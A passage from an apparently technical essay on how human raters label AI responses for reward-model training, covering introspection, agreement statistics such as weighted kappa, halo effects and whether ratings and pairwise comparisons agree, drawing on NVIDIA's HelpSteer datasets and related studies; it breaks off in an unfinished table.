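The keyword search used only the 500 most common words, so it probably missed many relevant passages. The model also checked the justifications for stylistic factors such as friendliness, humour and persuasiveness, and found them in only 5.9%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance.

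The figures support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to, because a justification can discuss a quality that didn't affect the choice. In the justification for the photosynthesis pair, the rater notes that both answers are correct, then prefers one for its style and formatting. The 61.4% is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often raters gave correctness as their reason.

The 5.9% for style mostly covers tone. Wang and colleagues counted other aspects of presentation separately. The model classified 38.0% of justifications as discussing how well written the responses were, 19.7% as discussing conciseness and 13.5% as discussing structure. The low figure for style is compatible with frequent disagreements about length and formatting.

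In 7.6% of all justifications, raters didn't say which response was better. Some of these raters wrote that the two were equal, but the scale forced them to choose one, so their labels can't be reports of a preference.

A more basic reason for caution is that NVIDIA had told raters which considerations should count, so raters had good reason to mention them whether or not the considerations had affected the choice.

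### Whether people know why they chose

People can explain their decisions with sensible reasons that played no part in them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When explaining their choices, people described differences in quality that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position.

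Wu tested whether people who compare AI responses notice when their choice is swapped. Fifty participants each judged 20 pairs from Anthropic's preference data and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page asking for an explanation presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants pointed out the swap in only 9% of these 200 cases.

In one case, a participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

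The experiment shows that a plausible justification is weak evidence of what drove a choice, but it doesn't show that raters choose at random. Participants couldn't see the other response when they wrote their explanations, and some explanations mentioned details that appeared only in the response they had originally chosen. Their choices matched the dataset's labels 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably close. Wu collected only binary choices, so we don't know whether people would have noticed more swaps when they thought the response they chose was much better than the other.

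Related research suggests that people often have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people construct preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations seem relevant then. One sign of this is a preference reversal, in which someone chooses A over B but gives B the higher score on a numerical scale. Other people have no view and answer to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish the two cases because, of the two, only a preference formed on the spot carries some information about what the person values.

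If raters construct their preferences from whatever comes to mind, written guidelines with a fixed list of criteria make it more likely that raters consider the same things for every pair. Their verdicts should then be more consistent, but may reflect less of what they would have wanted without the list.

There is also good evidence that people sometimes know what mattered to them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

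The correlations for individual people averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The correlations for homes were high partly because about half the people had relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. When people who relied on a single attribute were excluded, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than that person did, which suggests that people weren't just inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

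People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Their reports of whether they had used particular shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone, were only weakly related to the shortcuts inferred from their choices.

NVIDIA's raters had a task somewhere between those in these two experiments. They compared long texts, which don't come with a list of attributes, but they scored both responses on five attributes before choosing. A developer could repeat the test by Morris and colleagues by estimating from each rater's scores and choices how much weight the rater gave correctness, and comparing this with the weight the rater reports. This would be more informative than counting how often justifications mention correctness.

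This research matters most for labels that report liking, because only the rater can say how strong the feeling was. Reporting certainty also requires introspection, but Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were often more confident in their choices when those choices were better. The research matters least for labels that classify faults, because someone else can check whether an error is there, even if the rater chose a response for its confident tone and only afterwards found the error in the other one.

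### Norms and desires

Some philosophers and AI researchers think these judgments shouldn't be called preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that raters usually make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. They judge how good a response is as an example of its kind, such as how well it follows instructions, rather than how much they personally want it. On this view, training aims at a standard, such as harmlessness, and raters' choices are only data from which a model can learn it.

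A rater's answer can depend on whether they are reporting a preference or applying a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, but that wouldn't settle whether such a model would be good when legal and moral considerations also count.

NVIDIA's guidelines fit this account well. The rater who marks down a list for its capital letters is applying a standard, whatever their own taste. On this view, doubts about introspection are largely irrelevant, because a strength label should record how far a response falls short of the standard.

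One reply is that a preference can include a norm. A rater may prefer the response that a good assistant would give, and a utility function can represent that preference. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) grants that this is technically possible, but objects that people who follow norms need not be seeking any personal benefit, and that in some cases no individual preference can represent what they do. This dispute matters little for training a reward model, because the Bradley-Terry loss is computed only from the raters' choices, whatever their reasons.

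A stronger reply is that raters sometimes supply the standard themselves. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developers' own judgments to new cases, providing evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. OpenAI used raters to extend its own judgments when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases and stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let the raters for its 2022 data interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", which Coyne reads as a request for evidence. Those raters still judged responses against a norm, but they decided for themselves what it required.

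Whether a strength label reflects a rater's preference or a rule depends on the instructions. NVIDIA's scale appears to shift from preference to rule as the labels get stronger. "Slightly better" can reflect the rater's taste, while "much better" mostly applies NVIDIA's judgment about which faults are serious. NVIDIA codes these labels as 1 and 3 and averages them as if they were amounts of the same thing.

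The difference also affects how developers should treat disagreement. Coyne argues that a dissenting verdict is plausibly a mistake when raters are extending the developer's judgments. If they are instead providing evidence about what people prefer, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. NVIDIA dropped outlying verdicts and discarded pairs on which the remaining verdicts were still far apart. That is reasonable if the question is whether a response followed instructions, but it removes useful data if the question is which poem people like.

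Desires also influence the norms. NVIDIA's rule of preferring the shorter answer in a tie presumably rests on a belief about what users want. If most users would rather have the longer answer, a rater can apply the rule perfectly and still give the wrong label. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, but treat this as separate from learning how to assist. A rater can't easily separate the two, because judging whether a response is helpful requires some idea of what the user wanted.

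### Easier ways to report strength

Developers who do want raters to report how strong a preference is can try to make the task easier, for example with a slider. The rater drags a marker towards the better response, and the marker's distance from the middle records the strength.

A slider avoids rounding, since a rater who finds a difference slightly too large for "slightly better" can mark a point just beyond it. People can use fine scales well, as participants in the experiments by Morris and colleagues did when they reported their attribute weights on 100-point scales. But a slider makes written rules harder to use. NVIDIA could define when "much better" applies, whereas nobody can define when a difference should get 73 points instead of 68. Raters have to rely more on introspection, and two raters who perceive the same difference may score it as differently as 70 and 40.

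*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing a labeler two judged pairs and asking which preference is stronger, so the labeler doesn't have to give a number. The paper bases this on MACBETH, a decision-support method from the 1990s that builds a numerical scale from people's verbal comparisons of differences.

The answer turns the weaker preference into a margin for the stronger one. If $s_{\text{strong}}$ and $s_{\text{weak}}$ are the reward gaps of the two pairs, the loss is

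$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}})$$

If the stronger preference has a gap of 1 and the weaker one a gap of 2, the loss is 1.31. Raising the stronger gap to 3 reduces the loss to 0.31. Training treats the weaker gap as fixed during this step, because it could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking that gap or reversing the weaker preference. Unlike Meta's margins, these margins come from the model's own scores, so the developer doesn't have to decide how many points "significantly better" is worth.

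The two pairs can come from different prompts, so a rater can say directly that avoiding a medical error matters more than correcting a spelling mistake, even if everyone would choose the better response in both cases. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough such comparisons determine all the scores except for their zero point and unit.

Binary choices can also show roughly how much the medical error matters to a rater. A developer could ask whether avoiding it matters more than correcting an answer with five spelling mistakes, then repeat the question with 20 mistakes and with 100. If the rater's answer changes between 20 and 100, the rater considers the medical error as serious as somewhere between 20 and 100 spelling mistakes, assuming that each spelling mistake matters equally.

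To compare two preferences, a rater has to keep two prompts and four responses in mind. Asking for this right after the two ordinary comparisons would save some reading. The number of questions can also stay manageable, since Chittepu and colleagues used only two comparisons of preferences for every preference in their data.

It isn't yet clear whether people find this easier than choosing a strength label. Chittepu and colleagues derived some of their answers from scores that language models had given the responses, and got others by asking a language model directly. They cite research in which people judged more reliably when comparing items than when rating them, but present it as a reason for their design, not as evidence about how raters would perform.

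The question is also ambiguous in the same way as "much better". A rater may be more certain that fixing a typo improves a response than that one poem is better than another, yet care more about the choice between the poems, so either preference could count as the stronger one. A developer who wants to know which differences matter most could instead ask in which pair the user would lose more by getting the worse response.

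## Whether raters agree on the grades and keep the attributes apart

A correctness score of 3 is useful for training only if it depends more on the response than on the rater. Developers can check this by having several people grade the same response, or by asking one person to grade it again later. Scoring five attributes is also more useful than scoring one only if raters can judge the five separately.

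### Agreement between raters

Two raters who give nearly everything a 4 will often match without reading a word, so researchers usually measure agreement beyond chance. NVIDIA used weighted kappa, which also takes account of how far apart the two grades are. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a web platform for grading annotations, gives a formula for two raters that simplifies to

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

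Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first rater graded $i$ and the second graded $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each rater kept their own mix of grades but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because the formula squares the differences, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 3 and 4.

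For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After changes to the process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Between the first two stages, NVIDIA clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as whether raters should consider earlier turns of a conversation when grading coherence. Its contractor threw out the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. When a response had four or five ratings, NVIDIA kept only the three that agreed most. Clearer guidelines can make people grade more alike, whereas the other two changes mostly affect which grades are kept. The table shows only the combined effect of these changes.

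The final filter removed the roughly 10% of samples on which raters' helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. Although the filter used only helpfulness scores, it raised kappa for correctness almost as much as for helpfulness (by 0.078 and 0.085). Kappa for complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01 each. Raters who disagreed about a response's helpfulness evidently tended to disagree about its correctness too.

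### How filtering raises kappa

Wang and colleagues filtered the strength labels in HelpSteer2-Preference in a similar way. They report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels. Kappa rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three closest labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were more than 2 points apart. It rose to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average label rounded to zero.

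An example from NVIDIA shows how the first filter works. Four raters label a pair −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response. NVIDIA keeps the three closest labels, −1, 2 and 3, and discards the −3. The remaining labels still span 4 points, so it drops the whole pair. If the second rater had chosen 1 instead of −1, the three closest labels would be 1, 2 and 3, and the pair would enter the dataset with the second response marked "better". The dataset would then contain no record that one rater found the first response much better.

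With five raters, this filter can never remove a pair, because at least three must favour the same response and labels on the same side of the scale are at most 2 points apart. NVIDIA called in extra raters for the most disputed responses, so those responses had the most ratings to choose from.

NVIDIA's last filter, which drops near-ties, ensures that the three labels behind every remaining pair favour the same response, though other raters may have disagreed. If the three labels favour different responses, they can pass the spread rule only if each is −1 or 1. Their average is then close to zero, so NVIDIA drops the pair.

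Selecting pairs this way produces a high kappa even when the raters' labels are unrelated. If three raters chose among the six levels at random, 28% of pairs would pass the spread rule, and kappa for those pairs would be 0.83. Dropping the near-ties would leave 25% of pairs and a kappa of 0.86. (If −1 and 1 count as neighbouring levels instead of being 2 apart, the kappas are 0.76 and 0.77.) The raw figure of 0.489 shows that NVIDIA's raters weren't guessing, but the filtered figures are so close to what random labels would give that they are almost no evidence of reliability.

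Wang and colleagues compare the final 0.878 with the 0.791 for helpfulness ratings and conclude that the strength labels are reliable. But the raw figures are nearly equal, at 0.489 and 0.465. The same caution applies to the kappa of 0.890 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3-Preference, because NVIDIA again combined only the most similar labels.

A fairer test compares each preference-strength label with the choice of a rater who didn't help form it. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) withheld one rater when forming labels from HelpSteer3 data, and found that stronger labels better predicted which response that rater had chosen. Agreement was 100% when they tested labels against the raters who had formed them, but this doesn't independently confirm the labels. The withheld-rater result supports the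 order of the strength levels, though it doesn't show that the steps between them are equal.

Some of the discarded labels were probably not errors. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. NVIDIA accepted differences of up to 2 points in helpfulness partly because it recognised that some of them reflect individual preference. Larger differences can reflect preference too. Zhang and colleagues, who worked from individual raters' scores, found that raters favoured opposite responses in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after setting aside cases in which nobody had more than a slight preference. Taste and ambiguous prompts seem to cause most of these disagreements, so filtering out disagreement probably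 removes a good deal of signal along with the noise.

### Scores bunched near the top

Coherence had the lowest kappa at first collection and ended tied with complexity for the lowest, even though raters can judge coherence without checking any facts. This is partly because they gave most responses full marks or close to it. The average coherence score in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when raters almost always agree. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an AI assistant should use what it remembers about a person, two people checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa was 0. Because the first person accepted everything, chance alone predicts 99.5% agreement. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) calls this the kappa paradox and recommends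 always reporting the percentage of agreement alongside kappa. Its own raters agreed 95% of the time, but their kappa indicated only moderate agreement.

The effect on HelpSteer2 can be estimated from how widely its scores vary. Two scores picked at random typically differ by nearly 2 points for helpfulness and about 1 for coherence. Kappa implies that two people rating the *same* response typically differ by somewhat less than 1 point on either attribute, which is far better than chance for helpfulness but only slightly better for coherence.

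Raters therefore didn't find coherence unusually hard to grade. The low kappa still matters for training, because a reward model can learn what makes a response coherent only from differences in the scores, and few of those differences reflect the responses. Bunching can't fully explain the low kappa, since verbosity scores vary only a little more than coherence scores but have a kappa of 0.548, compared with 0.428 for coherence.

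### Whether comparisons get more agreement

Supporters of comparisons would expect raters to agree more on a choice than on a grade. NVIDIA's raw figures show almost no difference, but weighted kappa is an awkward way to test this because it can give the same weight to a disagreement over which response is better as to one over how much better it is. Two raters who each call a different response "slightly better" are 2 points apart, and so are two who call the same response "slightly better" and "much better".

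*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares ratings with pairwise choices more directly, using images instead of text. Panels of five people either rated single images on a five-level scale or compared two images, with ties allowed. The researchers then converted the ratings into wins and ties for the same 612 pairs. Unweighted kappa was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. At least four of the five people agreed on 65.6% of direct comparisons and 52.7% of converted ones. The modest advantage for direct comparisons may be partly due to the conversion, since people who rate images one at a time have no reason to separate two that deserve the same grade.

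Raters may not agree much when they compare two responses, either. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.428. Kappa ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation, a bigger difference than the image study found between formats. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people re-judged pairs from Anthropic's data and matched the original choice 59% of the time. Anthropic had reported 63% agreement.

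### Asking the same person twice

Raters may disagree because they want different things, but a difference in taste is a less likely explanation when one rater gives two different answers to the same question.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. They answered on a five-level scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers.

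| First answer | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Total | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

These rates imply a fair amount of randomness in single judgments. Suppose each person has a stable preference about a pair and reports it correctly with probability $q$, with independent errors on the two occasions. They then give the same answer twice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A rate of 68% corresponds to a $q$ of 0.80, so one judgment in five would contradict the person's own preference. For "slightly better", $q$ would be about 0.71.

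That calculation ignores ties, which make the participants look less consistent than they were. Someone who said "slightly better" the first time and "about the same" the second counts as not repeating the choice, even though the two answers are adjacent on the scale. The 58.6% is therefore further above chance than it seems.

The gap of 15 percentage points between strong and slight preferences could also easily be chance, because it is based on only 46 and 29 comparisons. The direction is plausible, and the researchers acted on it by using only the "much better" pairs to build and test their reward model. This left them with 291 of 673 pairs in which the participant had a preference.

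These participants reported which answer they would rather receive. Raters might be more consistent if they follow written rules, because they can look for the same faults each time, and less consistent if they judge other people's prompts, because they have to guess what the person wanted.

Stronger labels also seem more dependable in Meta's data from Llama 2. Its final helpfulness reward model matched raters' choices on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure". For its safety model, the match rate on safety comparisons fell more steeply, from 94.3% to 55.3%. Meta trained both models using the strength labels, but found nearly the same pattern for helpfulness when it trained without them. A model can't predict choices that raters make more or less at random, so inconsistent raters presumably account for some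 of the decline.

Meta had raters compare finished Llama 2 models with rival models on a seven-level scale, and measured their agreement with a statistic less sensitive to bunched scores than kappa. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Here too, it was near the low end when two models were evenly matched and near the high end when one was clearly better.

Raters chose "negligibly better / unsure" more often as Llama 2 improved, which is consistent with this, but better responses weren't the only change over those 14 batches. Meta also took on more raters and asked them for harder prompts, and the average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of these changes could have made it harder to pick the better response, even if the gap in quality had stayed the same.

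### Scores that move together

If raters judged each attribute on its own, the scores could still be related, because the qualities themselves may be. The correlations with helpfulness in NVIDIA's two datasets are:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In HelpSteer, correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness, calculated by squaring the correlation between the two. Wang and colleagues found that all four attributes together explain 73.0%, which they describe as a comprehensive account of what makes a response helpful. The other three scores therefore add almost nothing to a prediction of helpfulness once the correctness score is known. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 89% of the variation.

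Such a close link has three possible causes. Wrong answers may really be unhelpful, in which case the scores are accurate. The definitions may overlap, so that raters count the same fault under both headings. Or raters may let an overall impression influence every score, which psychologists call a halo effect. Only a halo effect means that raters are misusing the scale. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) also reports correlated scores, from people who judged tutors on four measures, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the definitions or the raters' perceptions were responsible.

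Helpfulness and correctness scores must correlate largely because helpfulness really does depend on correctness. A summary that gets the facts wrong is of little use, however well it reads. Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation was stronger in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer because nearly all HelpSteer2 responses were coherent, which left accuracy as the main difference between good and bad ones. Two other changes would also have strengthened it. HelpSteer had one rater per response, while HelpSteer2 combines ratings from three, which cancels some of the random error that weakens correlations. Helpfulness and correctness scores also varied more in HelpSteer2, and correlations tend to be higher when scores cover a wider range.

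Overlapping definitions also contribute to the correlation between helpfulness and correctness, since NVIDIA's correctness scale includes completeness and helpfulness is the overall score. A response that accurately answers two of a user's three questions loses points on both scales, although everything in it is true. NVIDIA's separate checkboxes for incorrect and missing information could be used to measure this effect. If helpfulness fell as much for responses marked only for missing information as for those marked incorrect, completeness would account for much of the correlation.

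**A halo effect** is harder to detect in these figures, but they show that raters' errors carry over from one score to the other. A kappa of 0.79 between single raters implies that the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.92, meaning that about 92% of its variation reflects the response and the rest reflects the raters. If raters' errors on helpfulness and correctness were unrelated, the correlation between the two averages could hardly exceed 0.92, even if the attributes were identical. The actual correlation is 0.94. A halo effect could cause this, but so could a rater who misses a false claim, scores correctness too high, and then reasonably scores helpfulness too high as well.

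The drop in the correlation for verbosity is similarly ambiguous. Wang and colleagues conclude that length influenced raters less in HelpSteer2, but the responses there were also about three times as long. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters preferred longer responses only until the text began to repeat itself. Extra length usually adds something useful when most responses are short, but may hurt as often as it helps when most are already long, in which case the correlation would fall even if raters' attitude to length hadn't changed.

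### Direct tests for a halo effect

Hosking and colleagues also tested directly whether raters could judge each quality separately. They had crowdworkers check responses for ten kinds of error, answering yes or no for each. Some of the responses had been written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but it should be no more likely than any other to contain false statements or contradict itself.

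The raters rightly marked these responses down for irrelevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The instructions had told raters to judge each error separately, and gave the example that a correct but irrelevant response should still pass on factuality and contradiction. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a first impression and then expected to find errors.

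The effect appeared for only some attributes. Raters didn't mark the misplaced responses down for repetition, formatting or refusing to answer. They also agreed more with one another on attributes that are easier to check. Agreement ranged from 0.94 for refusals, which are obvious at a glance, to 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to verify. Overall impressions may influence ratings most where checking is hardest, which would distort ratings of correctness more than ratings of verbosity.

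In a second experiment, the researchers instructed language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, without telling the raters. They then carefully checked a sample of the responses themselves to estimate how many really contained factual errors.

| Style requested | Errors found by raters (% of responses) | Errors found by the researchers (% of responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
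| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' sample was small, so the exact rates are uncertain, and they knew what they were testing. But the gap between the raters' and researchers' error rates grows from about 5 points to about 22, which is too large to dismiss. Collecting a separate correctness score doesn't stop a reward model from learning to favor a confident tone if that tone has already misled the rater.

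The third result is that checking for particular faults made raters give those faults more weight in their overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues collected overall ratings from raters who had checked for errors and from a separate group who hadn't. In almost every case, the error-checkers' overall ratings were more closely correlated with the errors than the separate group's were. In the separate group's ratings, factual errors counted for much less than refusals did.

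Each of NVIDIA's raters scored all five attributes, so some of the correlation between correctness and helpfulness probably arises because being asked about correctness primed them to consider it when rating helpfulness. A developer may welcome this effect, since it makes raters take accuracy more seriously, but it also means the correlation overstates how much accuracy matters to people who haven't just been asked about it.

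These findings may not carry over fully to HelpSteer, because NVIDIA provided the precise instructions, several examples and trained raters that Hosking and colleagues suggest would reduce the problem. Their own study gave crowdworkers brief definitions.

Other evidence suggests that people can separate two qualities when the difference is clear. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how similar two AI responses were, first overall and later separately for meaning and form. The researchers had edited some responses to change their form while keeping their content. Judgments of form correlated most strongly with layout, such as whether both responses used lists (0.59). Judgments of meaning correlated more strongly with how well the content of individual sentences matched (0.61). But these raters judged similarity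 rather than quality, so they had no overall opinion of a response that could influence their scores.

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, looked for a halo effect in existing human ratings of summaries, stories and conversations. They reasoned that a halo effect would distort scores most for texts that are good in one respect and poor in others. If it affected some raters more than others, raters would agree less on these texts. Raters agreed about as much on these texts as on texts of more even quality, so Li and Chaturvedi concluded that the halo effect probably didn't affect human raters much.

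This test would miss a halo that all raters shared, because they would be wrong in the same way. It also uses the raters' own scores to decide which texts are uneven, so if a halo had pulled a text's scores together, the text would have counted as even.

Li and Chaturvedi found much clearer dependence when AI models did the rating. The models' scores were less accurate for uneven texts with every rating method and model they tried. One model, asked only whether a summary covered the relevant points, marked it down partly for being disjointed. Telling the models to ignore other qualities made no consistent difference, much as the instruction to Hosking and colleagues' raters hadn't stopped one quality from affecting their ratings of another. Deleting off-topic remarks from a model's reasoning before it gave its score reduced the problem only modestly.

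A developer can't edit a human rater's reasoning in that way, but can assign each attribute to a different rater. One rater's low opinion of a response's correctness then couldn't affect its coherence score, unless the coherence rater had noticed the same faults. Each response would need five readings instead of one, and a confident tone could still mislead the correctness rater.

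## Whether the formats give the same verdict

Raters who give one response a 4 and another a 3 should also choose the first when they compare the two. Developers rely on this consistency whenever they turn ratings into preference pairs. The two main datasets that can be used to check it seem to contradict each other, and much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers collected the judgments.

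### Separate groups of raters

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran the first direct test with language models, using 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early assistant. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw both responses in a pair and chose one or called them equal. Both groups had the same guidelines, which asked them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgment. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of those judgments into a verdict.

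| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3 |
| Tie in both | 13.3 |
| Tie in ratings only | 27.5 |
| Tie in comparisons only | 17.5 |
| Opposite winners | 14.2 |

Bansal and colleagues found that the two formats disagreed on 59.4% of response pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format, and the formats gave opposite winners on only 14.2% of all pairs. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. Overall agreement was still weak. The verdicts matched on 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected from unrelated verdicts with the same mix of wins and ties.

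Some of this disagreement would have occurred without any change of format. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement on comparisons alone by checking a fourth person's choice against the majority of the other three, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, and scoring the table above by the same rule gives 63.1%, so switching formats produced no more disagreement than switching to one new person. But a panel of three is less erratic than one person, so two panels doing the same task would probably have agreed more than 62.7% of the time. The change of format may explain the gap between that higher agreement and 63.1%, but the study can't show how large the gap is because no second panel repeated either task.

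Ratings can also vary when the rater, the response and the format all stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for identical content that the same person had scored twice in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI responses. One person scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 the other. The researchers attributed 57% of such inconsistencies to content that gave people no basis for a stable preference, and 32% to content that people could reasonably judge in conflicting ways.

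Bansal and colleagues also tested AI raters. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs, and GPT-4's disagreed on 50% of a smaller sample. Differences between people can't explain these figures. But only 8.9% of the GPT-3.5-Turbo pairs had opposite winners. Many of the mismatches arose because the researchers recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5-Turbo's choice changed with the order of the responses.

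### What the raters said

Bansal and colleagues had new groups explain their judgments for 50 instructions. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither response included a blank. The first was a question about which person was better at peeling oranges, while the second was a short story about sharing the juice, followed by the answer.

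Raters who scored single responses gave the first an average of 4 and the second an average of 2, mostly citing broken rules. But two of the three raters who compared the responses chose the second. One thought it made more sense, and the other called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Both responses broke the rules, so these two raters seem to have based their choices on something else.

The paper's abstract describes the reverse pattern, in which raters reward dense responses and people making comparisons prefer accurate ones. With three people per format, neither case supports a general rule about which qualities each format favours. The explanations may also not give the real reasons, as Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed.

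In a second example, the formats disagreed without any conflict of values. Two questions about a historical counter-attack received average ratings of 6 and 7, but two of the three people who compared them chose the one rated 6. Raters mostly explained why each question met the requirements, whereas the people comparing them looked for differences between the two. Pairs on which the formats disagreed also had somewhat closer ratings, differing by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when both formats picked the same winner.

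### The same raters in one sitting

NVIDIA's data look far more consistent. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength label for a pair and the difference between the helpfulness scores of its two responses. Slight preferences most often went with a difference of one point (58.0%), and strong preferences nearly always went with a difference of three or four (93.4%).

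A high correlation can coexist with many mismatches, because small ones barely lower it. If two responses have equal scores and raters call one "slightly better", for example, Bansal and colleagues would count a disagreement. Counting ties allows a fairer comparison between the two datasets. About 27% of NVIDIA's pairs had equal helpfulness scores, and 45.5% of those, or about 12% of all pairs, still had a consistent preference. Another 7.4% of all pairs had unequal scores but no overall preference. Roughly 20% of NVIDIA's pairs therefore had a tie in only one format, compared with 45% in the crowdworkers' data.

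The remaining gap may arise because each of NVIDIA's raters scored both responses and then compared them in the same task. Someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to choose the second. Wang and colleagues also had raters score the two responses in sequence, so the scores were already partly comparative. The score difference and the strength label are therefore nearly two records of the same comparison.

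The size of the correlation supports this explanation. NVIDIA's raw strength labels had a kappa of 0.489 between single raters, which implies a reliability of about 0.74 for an average of three. Labels that unreliable could correlate at no more than about 0.86 with a separate panel's scores, even if those scores were perfect. The observed correlation of 0.90 exceeds that limit, as expected if the same raters' errors appear in both measures. This isn't proof, because NVIDIA removed outlying labels, which may also have raised the correlation.

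Other differences between the studies would have helped NVIDIA too. The two responses in each NVIDIA pair came from different sources, while one model wrote all the Alpaca responses, so NVIDIA's pairs probably had more obvious winners. NVIDIA also used written level definitions and dropped the most disputed pairs. To isolate the effect of the single sitting, researchers would need to give NVIDIA's pairs to two separate groups with the same training, one to rate and one to compare.

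*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* cites Bansal and colleagues as finding disagreement even among the same annotators, but the two groups of annotators in that study had no members in common.

### Features that are hard to judge alone

Moving from ratings to comparisons changes both the question and whether the rater can see the alternative. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments in which changing only whether people could see the alternative reversed their preferences.

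In one experiment, students said how much they would pay for two CD changers. One had better sound, with distortion of 0.003% against 0.01%, and the other held 20 discs instead of 5. Some students saw both machines and others saw only one. Some also learned that distortion in most machines ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

| What students saw | Better sound | More discs |
|---|---|---|
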